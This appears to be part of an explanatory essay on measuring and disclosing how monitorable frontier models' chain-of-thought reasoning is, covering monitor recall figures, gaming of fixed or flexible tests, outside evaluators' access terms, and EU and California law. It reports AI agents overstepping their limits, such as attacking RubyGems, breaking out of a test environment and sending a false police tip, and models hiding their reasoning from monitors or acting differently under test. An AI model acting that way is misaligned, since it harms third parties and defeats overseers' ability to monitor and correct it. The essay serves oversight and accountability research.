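| Recall, full-context | 84% (81–87%) | 91% (88–93%) |
| Recall, full-context, when told to hide | 58% (54–62%) | 79% (75–82%) |
| Legibility | 3.7 out of 4 | 3.8 out of 4 |
| Influential hints mentioned in the CoT | 66% | 78% |
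| Controllability at 1,000 tokens | 35% | 12% |
| No-CoT time horizon | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Reasoning exposed to graders | 0.3% of episodes, on office tasks late in training | None found |
| Opaque serial depth | 1.2 times the reference model's | 1.2 times |
| External agent runs monitored | 60% | 40% |
| Release decision | Minimum of 80% full-context recall met; minimum of 70% when told to hide missed, so no access to critical servers | Both minimums met |

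This table shows several things that an average score would hide. The action-only result has barely changed, so the decline comes from the reasoning. The text is about as legible as before, but it mentions fewer of the things that influence the model. Depth has not changed, so a new architecture is probably not the cause. Greater capability or the exposure to graders could be. The table cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but it gives an outside researcher a good idea of what to test.

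The reader can also estimate how the monitor would perform in use. If 100 runs in a million were bad and every run were monitored, the full-context monitor would catch 84 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 8% of its flags would be real. But it covers only 60% of external agent runs, so it would catch about half of the misbehaviour in them. The previous model was easier to monitor, with higher recall, but its monitor covered a smaller share of runs and would have caught only about 36% of the misbehaviour.

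### Fixed tests or flexible ones

Such comparisons require running the same tests on both models. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, found that standard, regular disclosure is more useful for accountability than disclosure at a company's discretion. Fixed tests would let readers compare developers as well as successive models.

But fixed tests become less informative over time. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and says it built a newer internal version of the test because it was concerned about contamination. A developer could also raise a model's score on a monitorability test by training it to mention hints in the format the test uses, without making its reasoning more open elsewhere. A model that recognised a well-known test might also behave differently during it.

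Davies and Bearman propose to standardize what developers report but let them choose the method. They also argue that a developer would struggle to game several indicators at once, because a high faithfulness score next to poor detection would look suspicious.

Flexibility allows another kind of gaming, though, because a developer free to choose its test can run several and publish the most flattering result. If five tests are equally valid and each result has a standard error of 4 percentage points, the best of the five will on average be about 4.7 points too high, even if the developer has not trained on any of them. Readers could not correct for this unless the developer disclosed every test it ran. Davies and Bearman do not propose complete flexibility either, since they specify the legibility scale and ask for standard scenarios and a shared set of threats.

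A test can stay the same from year to year without being made public. NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text, but the same approach could work for monitorability. An outside body could keep a set of tasks and a monitor unchanged for a year and publish only the results. Developers would also run newer tests of their own.

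When a test is no longer informative and needs replacing, developers should run the old and new versions together once. Suppose a monitor's recall was 80% for the previous model on the old test and is 55% for the new model on a harder one. If its recall for the previous model is 60% on the harder test, only 5 points of the 25-point drop come from the change in model. OpenAI did part of this in the Astra card, where it reported the results of two retiring biology tests a final time. For monitorability, the developer would also need to keep the previous model available and run it on the replacement test.

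## Who can check these reports, and does any law require them?

Outside evaluators can check parts of what developers report about monitoring, but mostly on terms the developers set. The EU and California require the largest developers to report on how they manage severe risks, but neither requires them to publish a monitorability score.

### Why a developer's own score is weak evidence

A developer usually writes the tests, runs the monitor, labels the bad runs and decides which results to publish. It also has an interest in the outcome, because a poor score can attract criticism or delay a release. Most of the tests are private, as Davies and Bearman note, so outsiders can rarely repeat them. Outsiders would also need the model's raw reasoning.

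The model itself can distort the result. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra became less monitorable when told to.

An evaluator can catch a large exaggeration by checking a random sample of runs. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor caught 90% of 500 bad runs. An evaluator reruns the monitor on 50 of them, chosen at random, and it misses 14. If the monitor's recall were 90%, it would miss about 5 on average, and it would miss 14 or more only about once in 3,500 such checks. The evaluator would also have to read some of the runs labelled clean, because the developer may have overlooked misbehaviour in them.

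### Why developers withhold the raw reasoning

The main commercial reason for hiding a model's reasoning is to prevent copying. A rival can train its own model on another model's text, which is called distillation. For hard problems, the reasoning is more useful to the rival than the answer alone because it shows how to reach the answer.

Raw reasoning can also contain hazardous material. A model might work through dangerous details about a pathogen and leave them out of its answer, but anyone who could read the reasoning would still see them. Davies and Bearman consider both reasons legitimate.

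One compromise is to show users a summary of the reasoning. This withholds much of what someone trying to copy the model would want, but a monitor can then see only what the summary keeps. A summary in clear English is also weak evidence that the original was legible. Summaries may be missing too, as up to 80% were in AISI's long cyber tests of Astra. According to OpenAI, AISI had intended to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations, and warned that missing summaries in ordinary use could undermine monitoring.

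The other compromise is to give the raw text only to vetted parties. Several companies did this in a METR pilot in early 2026, sharing internal models and their raw CoTs under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman also quote Google DeepMind saying it may share raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic is more guarded about architecture: it would "generally seek" to share architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but sees a high risk of accidental leaks.

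A weakness of vetted access is that the evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot's design. For example, METR let participants leave silently.

### Testing before release

UK AISI tests frontier models from several companies before release, so it can run the same tests on all of them. That makes its results easier to compare than the companies' own. But it had little time with Astra and could not finish testing the model as an agent.

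More time with the finished model would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. Many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

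An evaluator who has only the finished model cannot check many of the claims in a monitoring report. They can measure the model's controllability, but they cannot tell whether a grader read the model's reasoning during training or whether anyone had switched the monitor on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

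Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

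OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessments bear directly on monitoring. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls, and METR has preliminarily agreed to assess the company's monitors. METR will also look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies models' internal activity, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

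The terms come from the evaluators' and companies' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw CoTs, and selected evaluations |
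| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can have removed | Information in narrow categories, including customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

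Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because system cards also omit these models. But the unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will read them.

Apollo has a different restriction, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. The restriction matters for questions such as why a model's controllability rose, because the people who trained the model may know more than is written down.

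OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

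Timing may limit the public value of these assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 75 days after Astra, so a four-month assessment followed by a waiting period could describe a model that the company has already replaced.

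Redactions can also force readers to take a report on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not about monitoring. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

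A monitoring assessment could easily run into the same problem. Suppose METR concluded that a new architecture had made a model harder to monitor. Anthropic can redact architectural details, so METR might be able to publish its conclusion but not the layer counts or experiments behind it. Readers would have more than Anthropic's word to rely on, but they could not check METR's reasoning.

Their trust would then depend on METR's independence, which Gyges disputes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). He points out that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

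He wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Anthropic gives up any veto over publication in those terms, which addresses part of his complaint but not his point about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR, although doing so after a critical report would look bad.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents. It does not mention chains of thought. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives more detail and sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

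Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, when they put a model on the market. Under the code, they should report developments that matter for judging whether safeguards work, such as a less legible CoT. The code doesn't prescribe a test, a score or a comparison with the previous model. Constantin describes the Model Report as turning the reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for into a regulatory filing, but the code's wording is looser than that suggests.

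The example also fits Astra imperfectly, because the main problem there was missing reasoning, not illegible text. The general wording seems broad enough to cover missing reasoning, but a company could plausibly satisfy it with one paragraph. The public might not see that paragraph, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

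The code calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Act lets the Commission go further. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike METR or Transluce, these experts would not need the company's invitation.

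California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is binding and applies most heavily to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, measure monitorability or let anyone read raw reasoning.

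SB 53 can nevertheless make a voluntary promise enforceable. A large developer must follow its own framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If OpenAI's framework included a minimum recall on a fixed set of tasks, releasing a model that scored below that minimum could break the law. The pledge in the Astra card would be much harder to enforce because it sets no limit. A developer can also weaken its framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons.

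The law also requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers can report only the incidents they notice, so if a model becomes harder to monitor, reports may fall even as incidents rise.

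New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, with published safety frameworks and incident reports. The newer White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on outside checks. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But this is a pledge, and each company and its evaluators still set the terms of access by agreement.

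| | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mandatory | Model evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports; the Commission can demand access |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Model Report to the AI Office, with a less legible CoT as an example of what to include |
| SB 53 | Mandatory | Published framework, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Work with outside auditors or evaluators |
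| Monitorability results in system cards | Voluntary | Whatever the developer chooses |

### Accountability and the case against mandates

O'Keefe and Winter argue in a November 2026 Lawfare article that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They open with the year's incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. Independent researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of an outside organisation's test environment and hacked several companies.

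The victims of such an incident, and any court or regulator, will want to know why it happened. If the agent sent the false tip because it misread its instructions, the developer may need to write clearer ones. If the agent knew the tip was false and expected to gain from sending it, the problem lies in what the agent learned in training, and other agents may have the same problem. The action log would contain the same message in both cases, so investigators would need the agent's reasoning to tell them apart, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

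Readable reasoning provides this kind of accountability only if the developer keeps the record and someone outside the company can get it. METR's investigators saw the reasoning because OpenAI gave them access. A law could require developers to preserve the reasoning after a serious incident and give it to investigators. That would be useful even if the law set no standard for monitorability.

There is a reasonable case against also requiring a minimum score. The tests are still changing quickly, and a law that named either of the two tests OpenAI withdrew would have held developers to a faulty measure. A legal minimum would also give developers a strong reason to train models to pass, and training a model to look monitorable could make its reasoning less trustworthy.

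Mandates could also make developers less candid. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew significant scrutiny, including questions from a US senator. If a low score could also block a release, a developer would have less reason to run difficult tests or check whether reasoning had leaked to its graders. Giving more inspectors access to raw reasoning or architecture details would also increase the risk of leaks to rivals.

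Most of these objections are weaker against a duty to disclose than against a minimum score. Davies and Bearman argue that adding monitorability indicators to system cards would cost relatively little and would not restrict what developers build. They cite the recent disclosures as proof that voluntary reporting can happen. But they doubt that reputational pressure alone will preserve monitorability, because OpenAI released Astra despite the decline it had reported. A developer could also leave a more embarrassing decline out of its system card, and neither SB 53 nor the EU code clearly requires it to publish the figure.
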